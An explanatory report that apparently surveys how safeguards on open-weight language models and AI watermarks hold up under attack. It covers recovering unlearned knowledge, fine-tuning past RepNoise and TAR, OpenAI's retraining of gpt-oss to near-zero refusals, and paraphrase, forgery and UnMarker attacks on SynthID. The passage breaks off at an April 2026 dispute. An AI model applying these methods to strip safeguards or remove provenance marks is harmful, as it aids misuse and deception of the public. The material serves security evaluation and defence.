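θ stands for the original weights, U for the unlearning process and Y for the correct answer. I is the mutual information, which is zero when you can't learn anything about one variable from the other.

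Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with a retraining test. They divided unrelated facts into five groups of 157, had the model unlearn all of them, retrained it on four groups and tested it on the fifth. In the library's case, a tester would remind the chatbot of the murderers in four novels and ask about a fifth. Those four endings don't reveal the fifth, so a correct answer suggests that the chatbot still knew it.

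They reported a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy after this retraining divided by the original model's after the same retraining. For facts that Llama 3 had learned in its original training, such as the years of historical events, the rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods they tested. This ratio somewhat overstates how much the attack recovered, because guessing also earns points. If the original model scored 60%, a model that had forgotten everything would still score about 25% by guessing, giving a recovery rate of 42%, which is far below 88%.

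The researchers also invented names and birthdays, taught them to the model by fine-tuning, and applied the same unlearning methods. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods. A tester who used only invented facts, as some earlier studies did, could have concluded that those two methods really remove knowledge. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts superficially, which makes them easier to remove, but they tried only one set of invented facts. They also caution that their test can miss knowledge, for instance if each fact is hidden in a different place in the model.

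### Safeguards trained to resist retraining

Some developers accept that attackers will fine-tune the model to try to defeat its safeguards. *Representation Noising* (2024) introduced RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal representations of harmful text towards random noise. Its developers reported that, of the defences they tried, only RepNoise significantly resisted every attack. After fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples, the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions.

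The other well-known method is TAR, from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They first add an ordinary safeguard, then repeatedly simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model and adjust the starting weights so that the safeguard survives better. Training minimises

λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

In the first term, attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and E averages over many attacks. For weapons knowledge, L_TR is lowest when the attacked model gives every possible next word in a text on the forbidden subject the same probability. The second term penalises damage to the model's other abilities, and the two values of λ set the balance between the terms. An earlier version of L_TR rewarded the model for hindering the attacker's training. The model learned to disrupt the first few weight updates, after which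 the attacker quickly recovered.

Tamirisa and colleagues claim in their abstract that their method resists "hundreds of steps of fine-tuning", and they tested it against up to 26 attacks. In the version their critics cite, they claim up to 5,000 steps and 28 attacks.

Those critics were Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), who wrote *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They retested the models both teams had released, mostly using the kinds of attack each team claimed to resist, and often changed just one detail of the original test. Percentages in the table show accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where a successful defence keeps the score near 25%.

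| Change to the test | Developers' result | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|
| RepNoise: training examples in random order, five runs | Model stays mostly harmless | At two of three settings, the worst run was almost as harmful as the undefended model |
| TAR: five runs with different random seeds, for each of three attacks | Two attacks fail, one reaches about 45% | Best run above 60% for all three attacks |
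| TAR, first release: question put in the model's usual chat format, with answers read in full | About 25% | Above 45%, with no retraining |

A random seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the order in which a model sees its training examples. RepNoise's developers had switched off the shuffling of examples, so their test gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues reproduced that result, and the figures from TAR's developers also fell within the range of the new runs. The original measurements were accurate, but they came from runs that happened to favour the defence. If an attack works in one run out of five, a single test has an 80% chance of missing it, while an attacker who fails can run it again.

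Changing one training setting also made the attack on TAR succeed much more consistently. The researchers suspect that TAR still works mainly by disrupting the first few steps of fine-tuning, a weakness similar to the one its developers noticed in an early version. Neither defence seems to have removed the knowledge it was meant to block. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's harmful answers, and the TAR model recovered the blocked knowledge after training on material it was supposed to retain.

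TAR's main results were also averages over all 28 attacks, although 20 of these were variations on fine-tuning with the same data. Two attacks used a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute and largely broke the defence, as Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves reported. If those two had succeeded completely and the other 26 had failed, the average success rate would have been 7%, even though an attacker would use one of the two that work.

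Both teams discussed the retest with their critics. At the TAR team's request, Qi and colleagues mainly tested its second release, which had fixed the problem with the chat format but was overcautious about harmless biology questions. The retest and Łucki and colleagues' study share several researchers, so they are not fully independent. Deeb and Roger, who worked separately, also tested a RepNoise model and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

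Later work has tried to make such tests more uniform. *TamperBench* (2026) runs nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, and *TamperTest* measures a model's safety throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after. Resistance to fine-tuning may be too narrow a goal. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves can often manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources, without retraining it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) makes a similar criticism.

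### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can also assume that every safeguard will fail and test how dangerous the model would then be. In July 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found little sign that leading developers of open-weight models were doing this thoroughly. The following month, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, with such a study.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They easily reduced the refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

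OpenAI rates a model "High" risk in biology if it gives meaningful help that would let a novice create a known biological threat. The researchers compared the retrained model with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below this threshold. In biology, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one internal benchmark and lower on the rest. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Retraining made little difference to the model's hacking ability. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field.

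The non-profit SecureBio provided the study's outside measurements. On its four biology tests, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 on average, and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek R1, an existing open-weight model, when both could search the web. Wallace and colleagues also thank METR, which evaluates AI models, and the researcher Daniel Kang for feedback, but don't describe any separate tests by either.

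This is stronger evidence than a refusal rate because the researchers tested what an attacker could make the model do by retraining it. They also gave gpt-oss an advantage by not retraining the rival open-weight models, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added beyond them. But they acknowledge that their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and an attacker might gain more by putting back the material they had filtered out. The result is a worst-case estimate based on 2025 methods, and a better attacker could exceed it.

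Wallace and colleagues point out another weakness in the comparison with existing models. If each new release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer can truthfully claim to add little risk while the total risk keeps rising. A developer therefore also needs a fixed limit, such as the High threshold, and has to stop when a retrained model crosses it.

### Filtering the training data

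If a model never learned something, it has no hidden knowledge of it for retraining to bring out. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and UK AISI tested this idea by training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and learned from about 550 billion word fragments.

The filter has two stages. A program first keeps any document with fewer than two words from a list drawn from specialist biology papers, which clears more than 90% of documents. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those it flags as containing the unwanted knowledge. The process used less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more listed words, about 8% of the main training data.

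The filtered models scored low on the biology questions and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million word fragments of text related to biological threats, which O'Brien and colleagues say is more than ten times what models protected by other methods withstood. The researchers compared filtering with circuit breakers, alone and combined with latent adversarial training, but left out TAR because it took a lot of computation and had done poorly in earlier retests.

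These are the developers' own results on small models, and the unfiltered model answered only about half the biology questions correctly. The researchers released their models and code, so outsiders can repeat the attacks with different seeds and settings. RepNoise and TAR failed under such changes. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Circuit breakers helped with this, but no defence in the study withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied it with documents.

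OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It roughly halved the amount of some biology material in the training data, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction. Halving material is a much weaker measure than removing it, so this result is compatible with the earlier one. But a developer that reports only that it "filtered" its data has not shown that its model lacks the knowledge.

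### Whether raising the cost is enough

Defenders of these methods can reply that no safeguard holds forever and that one is still useful if it makes retraining more expensive. Qi and colleagues accept that RepNoise and TAR may do this in some cases. They compare the problem to certifying safes, where one rating means that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A safeguard could carry a similar rating if its developer stated the attacker's tools and budget and tested the claim against the best attack within those limits.

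The costs measured so far are low. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200. The attacker would also have to collect the 300 million word fragments and know how to train a model, and these requirements may deter a novice more than the price. Larger models cost more per step, but the post's author knew of no rigorous study of whether they also need more steps.

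One skilled person can retrain a model and publish the result for everyone else to use. Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models are already public. The cost of retraining therefore protects the public only if it deters everyone who is able to do the work and willing to share the result. A cost of $200 won't do that, but a cost in the millions might.

Modest resistance is more useful against accidents, since ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. The case for filtering is also good because it costs the developer little. The case for TAR is weaker because Qi and colleagues found that it made the model less useful when they tested it on a wider range of tasks than its developers had.

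## Attacks on Google's watermark for text

A watermark is meant to let people recognise a model's text afterwards. Unlike the safeguards covered so far, it does not limit what the model writes. In May 2024, Google DeepMind announced in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* that it would mark text from the Gemini app and website. Google published the method, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* that October and released the code at the same time. SynthID also marks images, by a different method.

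### How a tournament marks a text

Language models write in word fragments, but this example uses whole words for simplicity. Suppose the library chatbot has written "The body was found in the" and gives "library" a 50% chance of coming next, "garden" 30% and "cellar" 20%. An ordinary model would draw one word at random with those chances, whereas SynthID-Text draws many candidates and makes them compete to be the next word.

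1. The software combines the four preceding words with a secret key to produce a random seed.
2. The seed gives every possible word a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a tournament. The scores look like coin tosses to anyone without the key.
3. The software draws candidates using the model's own probabilities, so a likely word can appear many times, and pairs them off.
4. The candidate with the higher score wins each contest, and a random choice settles ties.
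5. The winners meet in the next round, which uses new scores. The chatbot writes the last word left.

Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024), the launch post for the public code, recommends 20 to 30 rounds. Thirty rounds would need more than a billion candidates for every word, but the winner's probability can be calculated without drawing them. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the formula for one round:

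new *p* = *p* × (1 + *g* − *r*)

Here *p* is a word's probability before the round, *g* is its score, and *r* is the combined probability of all words that score 1. If only "garden" scores 1, then *r* is 0.3. The probability of "garden" rises to 0.3 × 1.7 = 0.51, while "library" falls to 0.35 and "cellar" to 0.14. The contest gives the same result for "garden", which loses only if both candidates are other words. This happens 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time.

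A different key would favour different words. Over all possible keys, *g* and *r* both average one half, so each word keeps its original probability on average. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates Google's theorem that this holds for any number of rounds. The theorem supports Google's claim that the watermark does not make the text worse.

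### Why short or predictable text is hard to mark

The detector uses the key to compute a score for each word in a text, then averages the scores. Unmarked text averages 0.5 because its writer chose the words without regard to the scores.

In a contest between two different words, the winner scores 0 only if both words do, which happens a quarter of the time. The winner's average score is therefore 0.75. If both candidates are the same word, the contest changes nothing and the average stays at 0.5. Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026), in *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, combine the two cases. If *C* is the probability that the candidates are identical, the winner's average score is

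(1 − *C*) × 0.75 + *C* × 0.5 = (3 − *C*)/4

When half the contests pair identical words, this gives 0.625.

The detector also has to allow for unmarked texts that score high by chance. A single random score has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the average over 200 independent words has a standard deviation of 0.5/√200, or about 0.035. A marked text that averages 0.625 is about 3.5 standard deviations above 0.5, and roughly one unmarked text in 5,000 would score that high. With only 50 words, the standard deviation doubles, so the same average is 1.8 standard deviations above 0.5, and about 4% of unmarked texts would reach it.

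The watermark is even harder to detect in predictable text. If the two candidates are identical 90% of the time, the average is only 0.525, and the detector would need 5,000 words to reach 3.5 deviations. When a user asks for the capital of France, almost every candidate is "Paris", so the tournament rarely has different words to choose between.

Using 30 rounds gives the detector 30 scores per word, but the later scores provide less evidence of the watermark. In the example, the chance of drawing the same word twice rises from 38% to 40% after one round, and over many rounds one word usually ends up with most of the probability. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains that SynthID-Text can therefore use a weighted average that counts early rounds more. Google also provides a Bayesian detector, which learns from examples how strong the signal should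 be in each round and estimates the probability that a text is watermarked.

*Synthetic Text Detection in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) compared six watermarks with two detectors that look for general signs of machine writing. The detectors did better on short texts, while the watermarks held up better when someone changed individual words.

### What Google claimed and what it conceded

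According to a press summary by Nature Asia, Google's researchers claimed that SynthID-Text was easier to detect than existing watermarks. They also compared about 20 million Gemini responses and found no loss of quality in the mode that preserves average word probabilities. Omidi and colleagues quote the main detection result, from texts of 400 tokens (word fragments) written by Gemma-7B, a small Google model. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, the detector recognised 85% of marked ones, compared with 73% for the best earlier method. With texts of 50 tokens, it recognised at most about 30%.

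Google disclosed several weaknesses in its May 2024 announcement. It said that the watermark performs well after cropping, small changes and "mild paraphrasing", but that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence. It added that the method works less well on factual answers and was not built to stop motivated adversaries. When the *Nature* paper came out, Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind said a watermark should leave quality unchanged, detect text accurately and run cheaply at scale, but did not list resistance to a determined attacker as a goal, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024).

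The paper's supplement also includes a test in which paraphrasing reduced the detector's AUC to 0.7 for texts of 1,000 fragments. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Google did not define where mild paraphrasing ends and thorough rewriting begins, which makes the claim hard to disprove.

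### ETH Zurich's tests

Researchers at ETH Zurich had already attacked five older "red-green" watermarks. These divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, usually based on the preceding words, and make the model favour green words. The researchers learned roughly which words a watermarked model favoured by sending it many prompts and comparing its answers with ordinary text. MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* reports that they could forge the watermark about 80% of the time and remove it about 85% of the time.

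In December 2024, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev tried the group's methods on Google's system in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*. The Gemini app was unsuitable for sending thousands of similar prompts, so they added the watermark to their own copy of Llama 2.

The researchers could reliably detect the watermark. SynthID-Text favours the same words whenever the preceding words are the same, and their test for red-green watermarks looks for this consistency. The tester has to estimate correctly how many preceding words the system uses. A wrong estimate can make the test miss the watermark, because SynthID-Text leaves a word unmarked if the same preceding words have come up recently. The researchers found no reliable sign of a watermark in text from Gemini 1.5's programming interface (API), which matched Google's statements at the time.

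Forging the watermark was much harder. The researchers collected 30,000 watermarked answers of 800 tokens each, used them to infer what they could about the words the watermark favoured, and then used that information to write new text with another model. A forgery counted only if GPT-4 rated its quality as high and the detector, set to flag one unmarked text in 1,000, accepted it. The researchers added SynthID-Text's features one at a time to see which helped.

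| Watermark and attack | Successful forgeries |
|---|---|
| Older red-green watermarks | Above 80% |
| Red-green, with scores based on more preceding words | 15% |
| The same, with a tournament | 9% |
| The same, skipping repeated contexts (SynthID-Text) | 4% |
| SynthID-Text, with 90,000 answers collected instead of 30,000 | 15% |
| The same, with the Bayesian detector | 5% |

The Bayesian detector helps against forgery partly because it is trained on the watermarked model's own writing, while the forger has to use a different model. But it gives developers a weaker statistical guarantee about false alarms.

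The 4% is not a reliable upper limit. The researchers reused an attack built for older watermarks without adapting it to SynthID-Text, so the test has the same weakness as the static attack sets in earlier sections. Tripling the number of collected answers nearly quadrupled the success rate, and the researchers did not test a larger number. They also left open whether an attacker could do better by distillation, training a second model to imitate the watermarked one. *DITTO* (2025) has since proposed a forgery method of this kind. However, forged texts contained statistical traces of the attack. In an experiment with 2,000 forgery attempts, a separate test was likely to recognise the forgeries given enough text.

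The watermark was easy to remove. The researchers ran watermarked texts of about 1,000 tokens through DIPPER, an existing paraphrasing model, and counted a success only if the result kept the original meaning and the detector no longer flagged it. This worked more than 90% of the time, and nearly 100% when they first learned which words the watermark favoured. Against two older red-green watermarks, DIPPER alone had succeeded 2% and 26% of the time.

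The strict threshold contributed to this result, because a text with a weakened mark counts as unmarked. At a threshold that flags 1% of unmarked texts, fewer removals would succeed. But a school that checked 1,000 essays students wrote themselves would then wrongly flag about ten instead of one.

SynthID-Text resists forgery but is weak against removal largely because each score depends on a word and the four before it. A forger therefore has a vast number of combinations to learn, while a paraphraser who changes one word also disturbs the next four scores. If a paraphrase keeps each word with an independent probability of 80%, only 33% (0.8^5) of the original scores survive. The 200-word text that was 3.5 standard deviations above chance would then be only about 1.2 above it. Jovanović and colleagues attribute most of the weakness against removal to the longer run of preceding words, and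 suspect that the tournament adds to it.

These results confirm Google's warning about rewriting more than they contradict its claims. They also show that removal takes little effort, since an attacker can use existing software and doesn't need the key. A better design could make removal harder, but Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved that, under assumptions they consider natural, no watermark can guarantee that removing it will seriously damage the text, even if the key stays secret.

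### The layer inflation attack

Omidi and colleagues, at the Illinois Institute of Technology, started from a weakness in the simple average. Once only one word is left in the tournament, further rounds produce random scores, which add only noise to the average. In their tests on Gemma-7B with texts of 100 tokens, the detector recognised 4% of watermarked texts with one round, 88% with 28 rounds and 1% with 100 rounds.

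They then designed an attack that adds rounds to the ones Google runs. The attacker sends the same unfinished text to the watermarked model 1,024 times and collects 1,024 suggestions for the next word. These go through ten more rounds, in which the rarer word wins each contest. In the researchers' example, the favourite tropical fruit named in the text changes from mango to durian. When they applied the attack to 1,000 cases in which the detector had recognised the watermark, it then recognised only 13% to 16% of them, depending on the model.

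*Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, an ICLR 2026 abstract, claims to "completely break" SynthID-Text. The conference listing does not specify whether it was in the main programme or a workshop. The researchers' longer paper, from March 2026, limits the weakness to the simple-average detector. According to their analysis, the Bayesian detector does not get worse as the number of rounds grows, and they report the attack's results only for the simple-average detector.

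The extra rounds probably don't explain the attack's success either. Google's detector averages only the scores made with Google's keys, which excludes the attacker's rounds. If those rounds used random scores, the theorem about average probabilities implies that Google's scores would stay the same on average. The attack works because it favours rare words, while the watermark makes high-scoring words more common. The reported averages fell from 0.548 to 0.494, which fits this explanation because extra noise alone would not push them below 0.5, the average for unmarked text.

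Choosing rare words may also make the text worse. On a factual question, a wrong answer that appeared once among the 1,024 suggestions would have a good chance of being chosen. Omidi and colleagues report no measure of text quality alongside their detection rates. *MarkSec* (2026), a tool for comparing attacks on text watermarks, shows that the ranking of attacks depends on how testers define success and check quality, and that removal rates alone can overstate how well an attack works in practice.

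An attacker could in principle use the method on a deployed system, since it needs only the model's outputs. But an answer of 200 fragments would take 204,800 queries, and the service would have to continue the same unfinished text each time. A paraphraser on the attacker's own computer removes the watermark without querying Google again. Layer inflation is therefore a useful warning to developers who rely on a simple average, but it adds little to the threat ETH had already demonstrated.

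### Why forgery and removal do different harm

Removing the watermark hides where a text came from. A student could hand in a chatbot's essay as their own, or a propagandist could pass off machine-written posts as the views of real people. Readers are then in much the same position as if the watermark had never existed. Even without an attack, a missing watermark doesn't prove that a person wrote the text, because the text may be too short to mark or come from a model without a watermark.

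Forgery creates false evidence. Jovanović and colleagues give the example of someone who writes harmful text and makes it appear to come from a particular company's model. A forger could also put the mark on another person's essay to get them accused of cheating. If forgery became common, people who had used the model could claim their mark was forged, so even correct detections would be weaker evidence.

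Some forgeries don't require the attacker to learn anything about the watermark. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024) describes "piggyback" spoofing, in which someone makes a marked text false or offensive by changing a small part of it. If the library chatbot writes that the butler did not do it, a reader can delete "not" and circulate the result as the library's statement. In a marked text of 200 words, one change affects about five scores, so the average stays about 3.4 deviations above chance. The attack exploits the resistance to small edits that Google presents as a strength. ETH's 4% does not include this attack, because that test measured only newly written text.

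SynthID-Text's design is a reasonable choice for a school that punishes students when it detects a watermark, because resistance to forgery matters more there than resistance to removal. It is much less suitable for a regulator that wants to catch people trying to hide their use of AI.

### Google's response and the changes of 2026

Neither Jovanović and colleagues nor Omidi and colleagues include a reply from Google. Google updated its *SynthID* documentation four months after ETH's tests, and it lists the same limitations for rewritten and translated text as in 2024. Google also tells developers to keep their keys private, because anyone who has them could easily copy the watermark.

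The main change in 2026 is that more companies are marking text. The European Union's AI Act has required providers to mark generated content since 2 August. PPC Land reports that the accompanying code of practice calls for watermarks on free-form text longer than 200 fragments. Massin announced Google's signature in July in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (2026). Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that future Claude models will also mark their text, as will models from several other large developers.

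Google has also extended SynthID-Text beyond the Gemini app to text from the Gemini API. A reply in a thread on its developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, originally stated that API text was not marked, but this was corrected in August 2026. Google does not publish when it started marking each model's text. Attacks that need thousands of answers, including ETH's forgery method, are easier to run through the API than through the app.

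A later reply in the same thread confirms that the public has no tool for checking text from Google's hosted models. The company's detection portal accepts only images, video and audio, and the open-source text detector works only for developers who run their own model with their own keys. Google is developing text detection for its cloud customers but has given no release date. Until then, outsiders can test the published method on their own models but cannot measure how often Google's detector misses a paraphrased text or accepts a forged one. A public detector would let them measure this, but it would also let attackers keep rewriting a text until the detector no longer flagged it.

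## Attacks on watermarks for images and audio

Developers have more room to hide a watermark in an image than in text, because software can slightly change thousands of pixels without anyone noticing. Google announced its image watermark, also called SynthID, in August 2023. Earlier that year, researchers at Meta and two French institutions had published another, Stable Signature. Both teams report that their watermarks survive heavy editing, but deliberate attempts to remove a watermark are harder to withstand.

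### How a detector reads a hidden mark

SynthID uses two neural networks. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, explain that an encoder makes small changes to a finished image and a detector looks for those changes later. In simplified form, training searches for the pair of networks that minimises

E[ℓ(*g*(τ(*f*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*g*(τ(*x*)), −1)], subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε

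Here *x* is an image, *f* the encoder, *g* the detector and τ a random edit, such as a crop. The penalty ℓ is high when the detector gives the wrong answer, so the first term penalizes missed marks and the second false alarms. E averages over many images and edits. ε is the limit on *d*, the visible difference between the original and the marked image.

Suppose a hoaxer uses Google's image generator to make a picture of the library on fire. The encoder alters the picture before the hoaxer receives it, and the detector should still recognise a cropped copy posted online. The mark can also carry a message that identifies, for example, the model that made the picture. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, can store 136 bits.

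In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) retrain the last part of an image generator so that it puts a fixed message in every picture, without a separate encoder. A detector extracts the message, and a statistical test is used to check whether it matches. Anyone who can download such a generator could in principle retrain that part again to leave the message out.

Audio watermarks work similarly, but make small changes to the sound instead of the pixels. Google watermarks a video's images and soundtrack separately. According to PPC Land, Gemini can therefore report a watermark in ten seconds of the sound and none in the images.

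Content Credentials, which follow a standard called C2PA, record an image's origin in the file's metadata. This record can hold more detail than a watermark, but it is easily lost. A screenshot, for example, copies the pixels but not the metadata. OpenAI puts both on its images so that the watermark can still identify a picture after the metadata is gone.

### Invisibility, robustness and false alarms

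A stronger mark is easier to detect after editing but also easier to see. Google asked people to look for flaws in 1,000 generated images, with and without each of several watermarks. StegaStamp, an academic system, added the most visible flaws. It was also one of the most robust against some edits, and its detector recognised every marked image after the researchers added noise. Plain images are especially hard to watermark because they have little detail to hide a mark in. Gowal and colleagues say developers may do better to leave some of them unmarked.

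Developers also have to decide how much of the mark a detector must find. Stable Signature's message has 48 bits. If an unmarked image had a 50% chance of matching each bit, it would match about 24 of them. A detector that required 33 matches would wrongly flag fewer than 1% of unmarked images. Lowering that rate below one in a million would require 41 matches, but an attacker could then escape detection by damaging far fewer bits. Real images do not fit this calculation exactly, so Google sets its threshold using real unmarked images.

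The stricter threshold matters because Google expects companies to run detectors on most of the content people share online. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a detector that checked a million genuine photographs would wrongly flag about 1,000.

### What the developers claimed

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs with 30 ordinary edits, including rotations, flips, compression, changes in brightness, phone-style filters and added text or logos. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector recognised 99.98% of marked images after edits of random strength, 99.72% after the most severe versions and 98.06% after the most severe combinations of edits. The best competing system recognised 90.62% after edits of random strength.

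Fernandez and colleagues reported that Stable Signature identified more than 90% of images after cropping removed nine tenths of the picture, with a false-alarm rate below one in a million. Gowal and colleagues note that the Stable Signature tests also combined cropping with compression and brightness changes, but left out several kinds of noise. Google's results are therefore broader, but Google produced them itself, and the version it tested may not be the one that marks images in its products.

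People make all these edits to pictures for reasons other than removing a watermark. The training formula averages over such edits, whereas an attacker looks for the one change that defeats the detector. The detector is an image classifier, so the kind of adversarial examples that broke earlier classifiers also threaten it. An attacker might have the detector's weights, yes-or-no answers from it, a substitute model, or no feedback at all. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (2026) treats these four cases as separate tests, because a watermark can pass one and fail another.

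Google does not claim that SynthID survives every attack. Gowal and colleagues call perfect security impossible and say their main goal is to make attacks without inside access too expensive to run on a large scale. They report testing SynthID against some weaker attacks that redraw an image with another model, but give no success rates for any deliberate attack.

### UnMarker

*UnMarker* (2024), the best-known attack on image watermarks, works without access to the detector or knowledge of the system. Kassis and Hengartner of the University of Waterloo, who presented the work at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025, argue that every robust, invisible watermark has to be in roughly the same place.

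Kassis and Hengartner base their argument on an image's frequencies, which measure how quickly brightness and colour change from one pixel to the next. A clear sky has mostly low frequencies, while hair and the edges of objects have high ones. A detector has to find the mark in any picture, so the mark cannot depend on particular pixel values, which vary with the subject. A mark confined to one area would not survive cropping. By eliminating such options, they conclude that the mark must alter the overall strength of different frequencies across the whole image.

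UnMarker is an attack based on the expectation that watermarks use high frequencies if they leave a picture's content unchanged. "Semantic" watermarks, which can affect the content, are expected to use low ones. The attack disrupts both ranges, using a model of human vision to limit the visible change, and crops the picture by 10%.

The researchers tested seven academic systems on 100 images each. The table compares UnMarker with an earlier attack, in which a diffusion model adds noise to the image and then redraws it. Both attacks included cropping. The last column shows how much UnMarker visibly changed the images, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers consider images visually similar if the score is 0.15 or lower.

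| Watermark | Kind | Still detected after redrawing | Still detected after UnMarker | Visible change from UnMarker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu1 | Non-semantic | 8% | 31% | 0.15 |
| Yu2 | Non-semantic | 3% | 0% | 0.10 |
| HiDDeN | Non-semantic | 0% | 0% | 0.08 |
| PTW | Non-semantic | 16% | 11% | 0.14 |
| Stable Signature | Non-semantic | 0% | 4% | 0.05 |
| StegaStamp | Semantic | 95% | 43% | 0.08 |
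| Tree-Ring | Semantic | 79% | 40% | 0.10 |

UnMarker's main advance was against the two semantic systems, which had largely withstood redrawing. Stable Signature was already vulnerable to redrawing, though UnMarker changed the picture less. Stable Signature's mark had survived the loss of nine tenths of a picture, but after UnMarker the detector matched an average of 53% of its bits, close to the 50% expected by chance.

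Kassis and Hengartner are wrong to call a detector useless once it recognises half or fewer of the marked images. They argue that a random guess would do as well, but a coin toss would also flag half of the unmarked images. Their StegaStamp detector flagged 43% of attacked images and should flag fewer than 1% of unmarked ones, so a positive result would still be strong evidence that an image is marked. If each attacked image had an independent 43% chance of detection, someone who posted ten of them would have only a 0.4% chance of avoiding detection entirely.

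However, a detector for the whole web would need a stricter threshold. StegaStamp's message has 100 bits, and the researchers required 63 of them to match. By the coin-toss calculation, a false-alarm rate below one in a million would require 74. Attacked images matched only about 61 bits on average, so such a detector would probably recognise far fewer than 43% of them.

### How universal the attack is

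The University of Waterloo announced in a press release that "any" AI image watermark can be removed. Kassis and Hengartner's argument makes this plausible but does not prove it, because it rests on tests of seven systems and a process of elimination. Their results also suggest that frequencies are only part of the explanation. Cropping alone defeated Yu2, as they acknowledge. Without cropping, Tree-Ring's detector still detected the watermark in 98% of images after UnMarker disrupted both frequency ranges.

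A later outside test found the same weakness. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that UnMarker "benefits significantly from cropping" on Tree-Ring images and that Kassis and Hengartner do not adequately explain why. With cropping, the detector recognised only 18% of images, fewer than in the original test. In the same study, general-purpose image models, including GPT-4o, also removed many Tree-Ring marks, but UnMarker with cropping was more effective.

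Image quality is harder to judge. *DeMark* (2026) describes UnMarker as causing "noticeable quality loss", but it introduces a competing attack, so its developers have an interest in saying so. Independent evidence also gives reason for caution about the visual scores in the table. Gowal and colleagues found that automated measures, including one from the same family as those scores, correlated little with the flaws people saw in marked images. A test with human viewers would be better evidence than either side's scores.

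Some researchers are now designing watermarks to resist UnMarker, and *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) describes one example. Outsiders will need to test these watermarks with adaptive attacks too.

### The figure for SynthID

SynthID was not among the seven systems in the table, so the claim that UnMarker defeats it comes from statements outside those results. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* says that the attack worked more than half the time on different AI models, including ones that use SynthID and Stable Signature. Kassis told the technology website The Register that UnMarker reduced SynthID's detection rate from 100% to about 21%, a figure the United Nations University repeats.

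Neither university's account gives the number of images tested, the false-alarm rate, the version of SynthID that Kassis attacked, or a reply from Google. The 21% figure is therefore much weaker evidence than the results for the seven academic systems, though it is consistent with them.

The time an attack takes also matters because Google aims to make attacks too expensive on a large scale. Kassis said it took no more than two minutes per image on a high-end processor, while *DeMark* reports up to five. At those rates, a thousand images would take between 33 and 83 hours on one such processor. That would slow down somebody who wanted to flood a social network, but a hoaxer may need only one convincing picture of the library on fire.

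### The dispute of April 2026

In April 2026, a software developer using the name Aloshdenny claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID. He said he had needed only 200 images from Gemini and some signal processing, according to Weatherbed's article for The Verge, *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* He also claimed he could strip the mark from generated images or insert it into other pictures.

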